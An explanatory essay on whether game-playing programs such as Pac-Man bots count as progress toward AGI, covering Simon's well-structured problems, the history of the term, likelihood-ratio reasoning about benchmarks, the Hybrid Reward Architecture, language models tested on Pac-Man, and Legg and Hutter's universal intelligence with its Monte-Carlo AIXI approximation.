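# Whether game-playing agents such as Pac-Man bots show progress toward AGI, and what a definition of AGI should require

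## What it would mean for a game-playing program to show progress toward general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine whose abilities are about as broad as a human's. Researchers disagree about what such a machine would have to do. Many of the best-known AI programs played games such as checkers, chess, Go and the arcade games of the 1980s. When a program reached a new level at one of these games, some people took the result as a sign that AGI was closer. Others replied that it showed only that a program could play that game well.

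Pac-Man is a simple example. The player steers a yellow disc through a maze, eating dots for points and avoiding four ghosts. A Pac-Man bot is a program that plays the game by repeatedly receiving a description of the maze and choosing to move up, down, left or right, with the aim of scoring as many points as possible. Even if a bot outscored every human player, it still could not play checkers or answer a question.

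The bot is an *agent*, a program that repeatedly receives observations and chooses actions. The maze and its ghosts are the *environment*, which is whatever the agent acts on, and the points are the *reward*, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. A builder can write the bot's rules by hand or use *search*, where the program simulates the results of each move and takes the one that turns out best. In *reinforcement learning*, the program learns which actions bring the most reward by trial and error, usually over many games.

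More recently, researchers have used *language models* to play games. Developers train these models first to predict text, and often train them further to reason, process images and use tools. A language model cannot operate a game directly, so it needs a *harness*, software that feeds it observations, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. In *Playing With AI*, Gerrits (2026) had several models play the 1977 text adventure *Zork*. The harness was a Python script that passed the game's text to the model and entered the model's commands into the game.

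### What makes a game a bounded environment

An environment is *bounded* when its rules, actions and goals are settled in advance. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, gave the classic account of what this involves. A well-structured problem, according to Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, has some or all of six characteristics:

- a definite test for a proposed solution, and a mechanical way to apply it;
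- a representation, or "problem space", that holds the starting state, the goal and every state in between;
- legal moves that fit into the same representation as steps from one state to another;
- room in one or more such representations for anything the solver can learn about the problem;
- where the problem involves the outside world, a completely accurate model of how that world responds;
- basic steps that need only a practicable amount of computation.

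Pac-Man meets the requirements on this list well. The score is the test, the positions of the ghosts and the remaining dots make up the state, and the game's code determines what each move does. The last requirement is only that single steps take little computation. Finding the best route through a whole game is much harder. A maze with 240 dots, each eaten or uneaten, allows up to 2^240 combinations, a number with 73 digits, without counting the ghosts' positions.

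Simon saw no sharp line between well-structured and ill-structured problems. Even in chess, which looks well structured, no practical player can compute the best move, so a program maximises an approximate measure of a good position instead, and the opponent's replies keep changing the problem. Simon concluded that chess may be well structured over a single move but is ill structured over a whole game. Designing a house is even less well structured, because there is no definite test for a good house and a new idea could always add to the list of permitted materials. Simon's own list includes ice and camel's hides.

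He also remarked that the world hardly ever supplies a well-structured problem, so somebody has to prepare it. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, builds on this to object that when a program solves a problem people have structured for it, much of the credit belongs to those people. Chess became tractable for computers after a person thought of representing it as a tree of moves. The builder of a typical Pac-Man bot has already decided that the ghosts' positions matter, that there are four moves, and that points are the goal. A person playing for the first time has to work most of that out alone.

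### Narrow AI, and where the term AGI came from

The founders of AI wanted to build general intelligence, and they discussed games alongside that goal. In a 1957 talk, Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and that in "a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) quoted the talk and reported that no chess program could yet play even at amateur level. By the end of the 1960s, according to Roitblat, most researchers had given up on solving everything at once and turned to specific problems. The chess prediction came true thirty years late, in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov.

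The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" dates from the same year and did not concern games. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a conference paper from the University of Maryland, Mark Gubrud warned that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could set off an arms race. He used the phrase for systems that could replace human intelligence in practically any industrial or military operation, but it did not catch on then.

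The term came up again around 2002, apparently independently. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book provisionally titled "Real AI", which he thought too controversial. He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". The inventor Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for much the same idea. Goertzel disliked that term, partly because the philosopher John Searle had given it a different meaning and partly because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed an unfair name for systems like Deep Blue, which was strong at chess. Kurzweil instead contrasted "strong AI" with "narrow AI", a term that caught on.

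*Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) describes narrow AI as intelligent only at a specific set of tasks, unable to carry what it has learned into very different contexts, and typically in need of reprogramming by a human when the context changes even a little. If a version of Pac-Man subtracted points for every dot, a bot with hand-written rules would keep eating dots until somebody edited the code. Goertzel concedes, however, that no real intelligence will ever be totally general, though some are more general than others, so the difference between narrow and general AI is one of degree.

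Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that the term "AGI" became popular among researchers who felt that projects like Deep Blue had drawn their colleagues away from the original goal. In the same article, Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers the term as "a pejorative" that made everybody else's work look frivolous. She points out that many of the supposedly narrow goals, including game playing, later helped advance the field.

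### What "progress" can mean

Bryson's point and the complaint about Deep Blue can both be right, because "progress toward AGI" can mean several things. A result may be *evidence* that AGI is near. It may supply a *component* that the builders of later systems use. Or it may be a higher score on a valid *scale* of generality.

For evidence, the useful tool is the likelihood ratio: how probable the result is if a hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. Take the hypothesis that a certain program is general, against the alternative that it is built for a single purpose. Bayes' rule then gives

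odds of generality after a win = odds before × P(win if general) ÷ P(win if single-purpose)

Winning at Pac-Man is weak evidence that a program is general, because a single-purpose program is also likely to win. Suppose a general program would win with probability 0.95 and a single-purpose one with probability 0.90. A win then multiplies the odds that the program is general by 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06. If those odds were 1 to 1,000 before the game, they are about 1.06 to 1,000 after it.

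A loss would have been more informative than a win. With the same figures, a general program loses with probability 0.05 and a single-purpose one with probability 0.10, so a loss halves the odds that the program is general. Gerrits reasons similarly about *Zork*, where the best model scored only about 75 of 350 points, and takes the result as a sign of substantial limits in the models of early 2026. But this inference depends on how well a general player would have done, and Gerrits tested no human players.

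A win is strong evidence of general intelligence only if a narrow program would probably have failed. If a game were new to both the designers and the training data, one might give a narrow program a 0.01 chance of winning and a general one 0.60, and a win would multiply the odds that the program is general by 60. These numbers are invented, and in practice such estimates depend on beliefs about what narrow methods can do, which change. Roitblat recalls that Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1979 that winning at chess would require general intelligence. Anyone who believed that should have expected a champion chess program to be very strong evidence of generality, but searching a tree of moves turned out to be enough to win. People who then gave chess less weight as evidence could be accused of moving the goalposts, but they had learned that a narrow program was more likely to win than they had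 thought. The accusation is stronger against a critic who discounts every success in this way without being able to name the narrow method that would have achieved it.

Roitblat goes further, arguing that inferring general intelligence from a passed test is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, since a program could also have passed by using a trick specific to that test. He concludes that benchmarks are of no value for finding out what caused a success. He is right that a score is not proof, but his conclusion is too strong, because a score can still be evidence that favours one explanation over another without excluding either.

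Showing that a program is general would not by itself show that AGI is near. A narrow program can also be evidence about when AGI will arrive. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more probable the program's success would be if AGI were a few years away than if it were many decades away. For a bot that a competent programmer can write by hand, the two probabilities must be almost the same.

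One can tell whether a result supplied a component only by tracing its method from the game into later systems. The score hardly matters, so a mediocre player built on a method that works elsewhere would count for more than a top-scoring one built from rules that apply only to Pac-Man's ghosts.

A scale also needs readings that rise when a system becomes more general and stay the same when it does not. Scores on human tests partly meet this requirement when humans take them, because people who do well on one set of cognitive questions tend to do well on others. That link cannot be assumed for machines, and Mitchell notes in the same Scientific American article that a machine with a good score will not necessarily be able to do what a person with that score could do. A Pac-Man bot that doubles its score has eaten more dots and ghosts, but it still performs the same range of tasks. Counting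 solved problems does not help either, since, as Roitblat observes, a pocket calculator can solve a nearly infinite number of them. He doubts that a smooth scale exists, because research might appear to stall for years and then need only one more discovery.

### The first-step fallacy and the continuum reply

That doubt is old. In 1963 Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, the editors of an early AI anthology, defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus answered that, by this definition, the first person to climb a tree made progress toward reaching the moon. He later called the mistake the *first-step fallacy*, a name he borrowed from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. It is the belief that AI research has been moving along a continuum from the start, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, came up with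 the version people now quote, in which a monkey climbs the tree.

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) describes four fallacies behind the field's repeated overconfidence. The first is that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence, so when a machine does something amazing in a narrow area, people assume that the whole field is that much further along. Her examples are Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3, each of which somebody had greeted as a step toward something much broader. Following Dreyfus, she says that the obstacle this assumption overlooks has always been common sense.

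GPT-3 now looks out of place on that list. Its successors took on a far wider range of work than any chess program, and by 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind had called ChatGPT an "emerging" AGI. Something people hail as a first step may turn out to be one, and the fallacy is to assume so beforehand.

Some of Dreyfus's own forecasts were wrong too. He expected digital computers to do well at simple formal games such as tic-tac-toe and checkers, but to get stuck at chess and Go, which he thought required a "global intuition" that no such machine could have. He thought computers were already close to that limit, but they went on to beat the best human players at both games. A chess programmer who claimed in 1965 to be on the way to a champion program was therefore right, and Dreyfus was wrong to dismiss the claim. But Dreyfus also warned against generalising from success at formal games to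 unstructured daily life, and Deep Blue's success at chess did not refute that warning.

Feigenbaum and Feldman defended the continuum by arguing that existing programs stood at its low end and that nobody had produced any evidence, argument or theorem showing an insurmountable hurdle further up. Dreyfus rewrote the passage as the work of a fifteenth-century alchemist, confident of reaching the philosopher's stone because nobody had proved that he would not. The parody succeeds against the argument as they put it, because the lack of proof of an insurmountable hurdle does not show that existing programs can lead to general intelligence.

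Simon made a version of the argument that is harder to dismiss. He claimed that no real boundary separates well-structured problems from ill-structured ones, and that AI would need no new and unknown kind of process to move from one to the other. If he is right, methods that people developed for games might gradually extend to designing houses. Goertzel's observation that generality comes in degrees is consistent with this view. The critics deny a continuity in kind. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a report on a workshop where Mitchell presented the fallacies she had identified, describes the suspect assumption as a continuity between a chess computer's kind of intelligence and a human's.

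The two sides can agree on more than their slogans suggest. A monkey that climbs a tree gets slightly nearer the moon, but it can't climb past the top. Someone can likewise accept that generality is a continuum and still doubt that better Pac-Man scores will lead to general intelligence. A defender of the continuum can consider Deep Blue a dead end and still hold that another game-playing program used a method without such a limit. Deciding between them in a particular case requires knowing how the program works and how much of it depends on the game.

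## Pac-Man programs built only for Pac-Man

Three rules are enough to play Ms. Pac-Man, the 1982 successor to Pac-Man. Williams, Perez-Liebana and Lucas (2016), in *Ms. Pac-Man Versus Ghost Team CIG 2016 Competition*, set them out as a sample program for people entering a contest:

1. If a dangerous ghost is within 20 units, move away from it.
2. Otherwise, if an edible ghost is within 20 units, move toward it.
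3. Otherwise, move toward the nearest pellet.

The programmer who writes these rules has to know that Pac-Man loses a life when he touches a ghost, that the large "power pellets" make ghosts edible for a short time, and that eating all the pellets finishes the level. Once that knowledge is in the rules, the computer only has to measure distances. The program learns nothing from playing, so it will make the same mistakes in its thousandth game as in its first.

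A slightly more flexible program gives each possible move a number, using an *evaluation function*, and makes the move with the highest one. A simple evaluation function is

value of a move = 10 ÷ (steps to the nearest pellet) − 30 ÷ (steps to the nearest ghost)

where the program counts steps from the square that the move leads to. Suppose Ms. Pac-Man is at a junction with three exits:

| Move | Steps to pellet | Steps to ghost | Value |
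|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 2 | 10 − 15 = −5 |
| Up | 2 | 6 | 5 − 5 = 0 |
| Right | 4 | 10 | 2.5 − 3 = −0.5 |

The program moves Ms. Pac-Man up instead of toward the closest pellet, because a ghost is too near that pellet. Her apparent caution comes from the programmer's choice of the number 30. If the programmer had written 5 instead, the three values would be 7.5, 4.2 and 2, and she would turn left, toward the ghost.

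A computer can also choose some of the rules. *Low-complexity modular policies* describes an experiment on the first level of a Pac-Man clone, where a learning procedure assembled lists of if-then rules and kept improving on those that scored best. The learned lists were shorter than the hand-written ones and scored higher. They still scored below inexperienced human players, who averaged 8,064 points, mainly because they failed to catch all the ghosts while the ghosts were edible. However, in a review of similar work in *Analysis of Agent Expertise in Ms. Pac-Man using Value-of-Information-based Policies*, Sledge and Príncipe (2017) point out that users had to do much of the rule-writing before any learning began.

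### What the competition entries contained

From 2007 to 2011 the University of Essex ran a contest in which programs played the original Ms. Pac-Man by reading the screen. The default program won the first year, with a best game of 3,810 points. The 2011 winner reached 36,280, according to *Pac-Man Conquers Academia* (Rohlfshagen, Liu and colleagues, 2017), a survey of research on the game. The human record was 921,360.

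A second contest began in 2011. Programs had direct access to the state of the game, so they did not have to read the screen, and they had 40 milliseconds per move. Entrants could also write programs to control the ghosts, and every Ms. Pac-Man program played against every ghost team. Gizmodo reported at the time that the best Ms. Pac-Man score in the first round was 69,240. This score is not strictly comparable with the arcade scores, because the organisers had written their own version of the game, without fruit and with different ghosts.

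Many entries used search. One early program, by David Robles and Simon Lucas, listed every path through the maze to a depth of ten, noted the pellets and ghosts along each, and used a simulator to predict later states of the game. Maastricht University's *Ms. Pac-Man* program, which won one of the two contests in 2012, used Monte Carlo tree search. This method plays out many possible futures from the current position, averages the results for each move, and spends more time on the moves that have gone well so far.

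A search program needs no instructions for what to do when a ghost comes round a particular corner, and it can find escapes its programmer never thought of. But it can look ahead only if someone gives it a working copy of the game, including a guess at how the ghosts will move. Greg Foderaro and colleagues put great effort into modeling how the arcade ghosts make decisions, and the program that used their model averaged 38,172 points on the original game, with a best of 65,200.

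Other researchers evolved their players. They started with random controllers, kept the ones that scored best, altered them slightly and repeated the process. Lucas evolved a neural network this way, but he first had to choose its inputs, such as the distances to ghosts and other important objects. Marcus Gallagher and Mark Ledwich gave their networks only minimal information from the screen and no knowledge of the rules. Sledge and Príncipe say that these networks played reasonably well. However, the game was easier, since most of the experiments used a single, almost predictable ghost and no power pellets, as Williams and colleagues note.

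### The Hybrid Reward Architecture

In 2017 a program from Microsoft's Maluuba laboratory scored 999,990 points on the Atari version of Ms. Pac-Man, the highest score possible because the counter resets to zero at a million. *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) explains how the program worked.

A typical reinforcement learner estimates one quantity for each move, the total reward it can expect from then on. In Ms. Pac-Man this depends on more than 150 objects, which can form about 10^77 different situations. The Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) replaces this one very hard estimate with many easy ones:

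1. Code that the designers wrote finds Ms. Pac-Man, the pellets, the fruit and the ghosts on the screen.
2. As Ms. Pac-Man wanders around, the program creates a separate estimate for each place she reaches. This is a number between 0 and 1 for each move, which is higher if the move makes her likely to get to that place soon. The program learned almost 1,800 of these estimates, each simple enough to store in a lookup table.
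3. For every object on the screen, the program takes the estimate for the object's location and multiplies it by a weight. The weights are 10 for a pellet, 50 for a power pellet, 200 for fruit, 1,000 for an edible ghost and −1,000 for a dangerous one.
4. For each move, the program adds up the results for all the objects. It then makes the move with the highest total.

The value of action *a* in situation *s* is Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a), with one term for each object. On a screen with one pellet, one fruit and one dangerous ghost, the estimates for moving left might be 0.9, 0.1 and 0.05, for a total of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 200 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −21. If the estimates for moving right are 0.5, 0.02 and 0.005, the total is 5 + 4 − 5 = 4, so Ms. Pac-Man goes right.

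With these weights the program improved to about 10,000 points and then got worse. Van Seijen and colleagues studied its games and found that when only a few pellets remained, the ghost terms outweighed everything else and Ms. Pac-Man could not finish the level. They rescaled the positive terms and reduced the ghost weight to −10, which solved the problem. That repair belongs on the list of what people contributed:

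- the code that recognises the objects
- the division of the score into one part per object
- the knowledge that only Ms. Pac-Man's position and direction matter for reaching a place in a given maze
- the weights, and a penalty for touching a ghost, which the game's own scoring lacks
- random behaviour during the first 50 steps of a game, and a bonus for moves the program has rarely tried

The program learned on its own how the game's four mazes are laid out, where the pellets are and where each move leads. It scored 25,304 points, while the human player used for comparison scored 15,693.

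The score rose from 25,304 to 999,990 when Van Seijen and colleagues also had the program record every sequence of moves that completed a level without losing a life, and repeat it when the same level came up again. This works because the Atari version draws its "random" numbers from the same starting point every time, so the same moves lead to the same result. They presented the experiment as a way of exploiting a weakness in the standard test and said that the memory does not generalise. The ghosts in the original Pac-Man follow fixed rules, and human players exploited this too, by memorising routes from strategy guides. Ms. Pac-Man's designers made the ghosts in the arcade version partly random, which forced players to improvise.

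### Why a higher score can be weaker evidence

In 2015 DeepMind published a program that learned to play many Atari games from the pixels on the screen. Ms. Pac-Man was one of its poor results. Van Seijen and colleagues list its score beside their own, for games that always begin in the same way and for games that begin at a random point in a human player's game:

| Player | Fixed start | Random start |
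|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 308 | 198 |
| DeepMind's 2015 learner | 2,311 | 764 |
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| HRA | 25,304 | 23,770 |
| HRA with memorised moves | 999,990 | not tested |

The record score is more than 400 times DeepMind's, but it is weaker evidence of generality. A program with ready-made object recognition, hand-set weights and a store of winning moves would probably do well at Ms. Pac-Man whether or not it could do anything else, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the score is little evidence either way. DeepMind's learner had no such help with this game. Its 2,311 points are not impressive evidence on their own, and the case for its generality has to rest on how the same design did on other games.

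The designers' help explains only part of HRA's advantage. Van Seijen and colleagues gave another learner, A3C, similar information about where the objects were, and its score rose only from 2,168 to 2,423. Most of HRA's advantage therefore came from something other than the object recognition, most likely from splitting up the reward. A learner that split the reward also beat a standard one on a small fruit-collecting task. Van Seijen and colleagues argue that many real-world tasks allow a similar split. If they are right, HRA could supply a useful component for other systems.

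### Changing the ghosts or the maze

Changing the details of a game can show how much a program depends on them. HRA passed a mild version of this test. When it started from random points, its score fell by only 6%, while the score of DeepMind's learner fell by two thirds. The version of HRA without the memorised moves had clearly learned more than one fixed route. But van Seijen and colleagues tested it only on the game's own four mazes, and it learns its location estimates separately for each maze, so it would have to build new ones for a fifth.

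Changing the ghosts can make a much bigger difference. Williams and colleagues had their three-rule program play 1,000 games against each of three ghost teams. They also tested a version that could see only along straight corridors and moved at random when it saw nothing to act on. The average scores were:

| | Ghosts see everything | Ghosts see only along corridors | The same, but ghosts share sightings |
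|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man sees everything | 3,896 | 17,257 | 5,769 |
| Ms. Pac-Man sees only along corridors | 1,754 | 2,708 | 2,349 |

The numbers in the top row all come from the same three rules. The program scored over four times as much against ghosts that often lost sight of it, but it had not become any better at the game.

*Ensemble Framework for Real-time Decision Making* (2017) describes a stronger Ms. Pac-Man player that usually lasted until the time limit, at around level 12, often without losing a life. It was especially good against aggressive, predictable ghosts, which it could gather together and eat one after another. But against Memetix, one of the best ghost teams from the competition, it rarely got past the first level, so its earlier results depended heavily on weak opponents. It is unclear whether a more general player would have done better, because no human scores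 are available for comparison and ghosts that cooperate well may be able to beat anyone.

Specialised programs can sometimes handle new mazes. Atif Alhejali and Lucas evolved controllers using several mazes, partly to stop them from focusing too much on ghosts and too little on pellets. Sledge and Príncipe report that these controllers also worked well in new environments.

### Language models on Pac-Man

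In 2026 several groups tested language models, which are not built for Pac-Man, on the game. *Where It Breaks* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small model, by describing the maze to it in text. To clear a maze, the model had to eat all the ordinary pellets within 512 moves, with three spare lives. At first it cleared the maze in none of 96 games with four ghosts. Wang and colleagues then trained it by reinforcement learning for about 175 hours, starting with tiny mazes and a single ghost. Afterwards it cleared the maze in 78 of 96 games, played on eight mazes it had not trained on. The researchers also used those eight mazes to choose which version of the model to report, so the result may be slightly inflated.

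The model succeeded on unfamiliar mazes, which memorised routes cannot explain, so it had learned something more general about Pac-Man. But what it learned was not general enough for the next level of difficulty, where a version that had cleared 77 of 96 games cleared none. That level had a bigger maze with a different layout and 192 pellets instead of 118.

Training scores could also be misleading. In one batch, the model cleared all 192 games, but many had resumed from saved positions near the end. Of the 132 games that resumed on the hardest mazes, 48 began with only one pellet left.

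In another experiment, Wang and colleagues gave the model screenshots of one fixed maze. The software around the model, called the harness, used the game's internal data to suggest routes and check them for danger, and the model chose among them. With a basic harness, the original model cleared 17 of 64 games. Better safety checks raised this to 37 without any change to the model. The model they had adapted to the game went from 40 to 62 when they improved the harness. Someone who saw only the final 62 could credit the model with skill that partly came from the harness.

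In *Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to write game-playing programs instead of choosing each move. Here the language model does the job of the person who wrote the three rules. The Pac-Man program is still narrow, even if the model that wrote it is not. The best Pac-Man program, written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 36.3 points in the test's own version of the game, and three models' programs scored nothing. Tong and colleagues give no human score for comparison.

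Tong and colleagues gave even these programs code that correctly read the state of the game. When GPT-5.6 Luna had to use its own code for this, its average across all 16 games in the test fell from 0.255 to 0.013, on a scale where 1 is the best score any of the models achieved. *GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on 34 browser games including Pac-Man, likewise found even the best agent far below human level overall. None of these tests included the strongest models of late 2026, so they do not show how well a language model can play Pac-Man.

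## A general learning program tested on Pac-Man

Developers usually build a good deal of knowledge about ghosts and pellets into a Pac-Man program. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010) tested a program that started with no such knowledge. It received strings of bits and a reward, and had to learn what the bits meant and what its four actions did. The same program also learned eight smaller games, including tic-tac-toe and a simple form of poker. Its design comes from a mathematical theory of general intelligence that includes a scale for comparing specialist and generalist agents.

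### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "AGI", developed the scale with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, reviewed dozens of definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), adding up over every environment μ in the set E

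- π is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which takes the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. It may involve chance, as long as a program can compute the probabilities.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
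- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, a number from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Mathematicians call it the *Kolmogorov complexity*.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

A short program can print a trillion zeros in a loop, so that string has a low Kolmogorov complexity. A long record of coin tosses almost always has a high one, because no program much shorter than the record can reproduce it.

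There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter halve the weight for every extra bit of complexity. This is a version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 is supposed to answer 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and gives 58 next.

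Suppose there were only three environments: a button that gives a reward whenever the agent presses it, a pair of buttons that give a reward only if the agent alternates between them, and Pac-Man. The numbers in this example are invented, and a real Pac-Man program would be far longer than 10 bits.

| Environment | K | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One button | 2 | 1/4 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
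| Alternating buttons | 3 | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Pac-Man | 10 | 1/1,024 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The specialist's universal intelligence is 0.025 + 0.0125 + 0.001, or about 0.04. The generalist's is 0.15 + 0.0625 + 0.0001, or about 0.21. The generalist scores much higher despite being bad at Pac-Man, because even perfect play at Pac-Man adds less than 0.001. A Pac-Man bot would therefore raise its universal intelligence far more by learning to press the right button than by doubling its points in the game.

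Legg and Hutter make the same argument about Deep Blue. They compare it with a very simple learner that keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action after each observation. The learner usually takes the action with the best record and chooses at random one time in ten. They conclude that this learner is more intelligent than Deep Blue, which cannot exploit even trivial patterns outside chess.

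The simple learner, however, cannot master the alternating buttons, because it has no memory of which one it pressed last. It also does badly on a playground slide where resting at the bottom gives a small reward each turn, while climbing gives none but leads to a ride worth sixteen times as much as a turn of resting. An agent that remembers its recent actions and plans two steps ahead can handle both, so it scores higher.

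### AIXI, the best possible agent

Hutter gave the name AIXI to the agent with the highest possible universal intelligence. It is a mathematical definition, not a working program. At every step, AIXI would do the following:

1. Go through every program that might be the environment, and discard those that do not reproduce everything it has seen so far.
2. Give each remaining program a weight of 2^(−length), so that shorter programs count for more.
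3. Use these programs to predict what would follow each possible action, each possible action after that, and so on for a fixed number of steps.
4. Take the action that leads to the most reward on average, assuming that it will also choose the best action at every later step.

Suppose only two programs fit what AIXI has seen in a maze. A 3-bit program predicts that going left earns 10 points, and a 5-bit program predicts that going left runs into a ghost and loses 50. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, which become probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 when scaled to add up to 1. The expected score for going left is therefore 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2 points. If both programs predict that going right earns nothing, AIXI goes right, even though the simpler program predicts a gain from going left.

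No computer can run AIXI. Some programs run forever without producing a result, and no general method can identify all of them, so AIXI could never finish working out which programs fit. Looking ahead would also take far too long. With the four actions and 65,536 possible observations in the Pac-Man test, there are 262,144 combinations for a single step and about 5 × 10^21 for four steps.

### How the approximation works

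Veness and colleagues replaced AIXI's list of all possible programs with a predictor that learns from experience. Their version also samples possible futures instead of examining all of them.

The predictor works on bits. In the Pac-Man test, each move produces 26 of them: 2 for the action, 16 for the observation and 8 for the reward. To predict the next bit, the program looks at the bits just before it, called the *context*, and counts what followed the same context in the past. If *a* zeros and *b* ones followed it, the estimated probability of a one is

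(b + ½) ÷ (a + b + 1)

Before there is any experience, this gives ½. After one zero and three ones, it gives 3.5 ÷ 5 = 0.7.

It is hard to know in advance how long the context should be. A short one may leave out the bit that matters, while a long one may never occur twice. A *prediction suffix tree* varies the length according to the most recent bits. For example, a tree might use only the last bit if that bit is a 1, but the last two bits if it is a 0. The program averages the predictions of all trees up to a maximum depth, and gives more weight to those that are simple and have predicted well. A tree's starting weight is 2^(−length of its description), which imitates the way AIXI gives more weight to shorter programs.

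The number of trees is enormous, but *context tree weighting* computes the exact average over them in time proportional to the depth. For Pac-Man, the maximum depth was 96 bits, so the predictor used slightly less than the last four moves.

The program chooses its moves by Monte Carlo tree search, as Maastricht University's *Ms. Pac-Man* program did, but the learned predictor takes the place of a ready-made copy of the game. Each imagined game has four stages:

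1. Starting from the present, the program follows actions that have gone well in earlier imagined games or that it has rarely tried.
2. When it reaches a situation that is not yet in its tree, it adds it.
3. It continues with random actions up to a fixed number of moves ahead, while the predictor generates the observations and rewards.
4. It adds up the rewards and updates the average for every action along the way.

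To decide which action to try in the first stage, the program calculates

average reward, scaled to between 0 and 1 + C × √(log of total tries ÷ tries of this action)

where C is a number that the designers choose. Suppose C is 0.5 and the program has imagined 100 games from the present position. It went left in 80 of them, with an average of 0.6, and up in 5, with an average of 0.5. Left gets 0.6 + 0.12 = 0.72 and up gets 0.5 + 0.48 = 0.98, so the program tries up next, because it knows so little about that direction. In the Pac-Man test it imagined 500 games before each move while it was learning, and looked four moves ahead.

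AIXI does not need to be told to explore, because it would try something new whenever the information was likely to be useful later. A program that looks only four moves ahead will miss most of these later benefits, so Veness and colleagues made theirs move at random very often at first and less often as it gained experience. By their formula, the program was still choosing about 61% of its moves at random after 50,000 moves of Pac-Man, and about 8% after 250,000.

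### The Pac-Man test

In this version of Pac-Man, the agent could not see the whole maze, which measured 17 by 17 squares and contained four ghosts. After each move it received 16 bits:

- four for whether there was a wall on each side
- four for whether a ghost was in view in each direction
- four for whether food was in view in each direction
- three for whether it could smell food within two, three or four squares
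- one for whether a power pill was in effect

This allows 2^16, or 65,536, different observations. The game itself has far more states. Veness and colleagues put the number at 10^60, and a later paper puts it at about 10^56.

The agent lost 1 point for every move, 10 for running into a wall and 50 for being caught. It gained 10 for each piece of food and 100 for eating all of it. Food appeared on about half of the empty squares, in a new arrangement each game. Nobody told the agent what the bits stood for.

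Veness and colleagues watched the agent play and reported that it had learned to avoid walls, find food and run away from ghosts. Its results improved with more experience and with more imagined games per move. It had not learned to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, but they list no reward for catching one in their description of the scoring, so it may have had little reason to. It also sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in sight. This may be because its memory covered only four moves, and in such a corridor the last four observations can all be the same.

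Veness and colleagues gave no human score for this version of the game, and nobody knew what the best possible score was. The eight smaller games were easier to judge, and on all of them the program came close to the best possible result:

| Game | Difficulty | Moves of experience |
|---|---|---|
| Maze of four squares in a row | All squares look the same | 5,000 |
| Cheese maze | Some squares look the same | 2,500 |
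| Tiger behind one of two doors | Listening gives the right door 85% of the time | 25,000 |
| Extended tiger | The agent must also stand up before opening a door | 50,000 |
| 4 × 4 grid | All squares look the same | 25,000 |
| Tic-tac-toe | The agent does not know which moves are legal | 500,000 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | The opponent repeats rock after winning with it | 10,000 |
| Kuhn poker, with three cards | The opponent plays an optimal strategy | 5,000,000 |

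The program matched or beat two earlier general learners on these games. But half a million moves is a lot of practice for tic-tac-toe against an opponent who moves at random, so the program's skill-acquisition efficiency (how little experience it needed to become good at something new) was poor.

The program also had more human help than "told nothing about the game" implies. For each game, Veness and colleagues chose how many bits of context it used, how far it looked ahead and how quickly it reduced its random moves. In Pac-Man they also gave the agent senses that reported walls, ghosts and food, so it never had to find a ghost in an image. They thought it unrealistic to expect the program to cope with real images or sound.

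Even so, this mediocre Pac-Man player is better evidence of generality than the program that scored 999,990 points on *Ms. Pac-Man*, because a program built only for Pac-Man would have failed at the tiger game and at poker. It is less clear how much the Pac-Man result itself adds to that evidence.

### A controller without memory

*Efficient Learning and Planning with Compressed Predictive States* (Hamilton, Fard and Pineau, 2013) used the game to test its own learning agents, which build a model of the environment from past observations. A simpler controller, included for comparison, beat all of them. It learned from experience but chose each action from the current observation alone, even though the agent sees so little at a time that the game seems to require memory.

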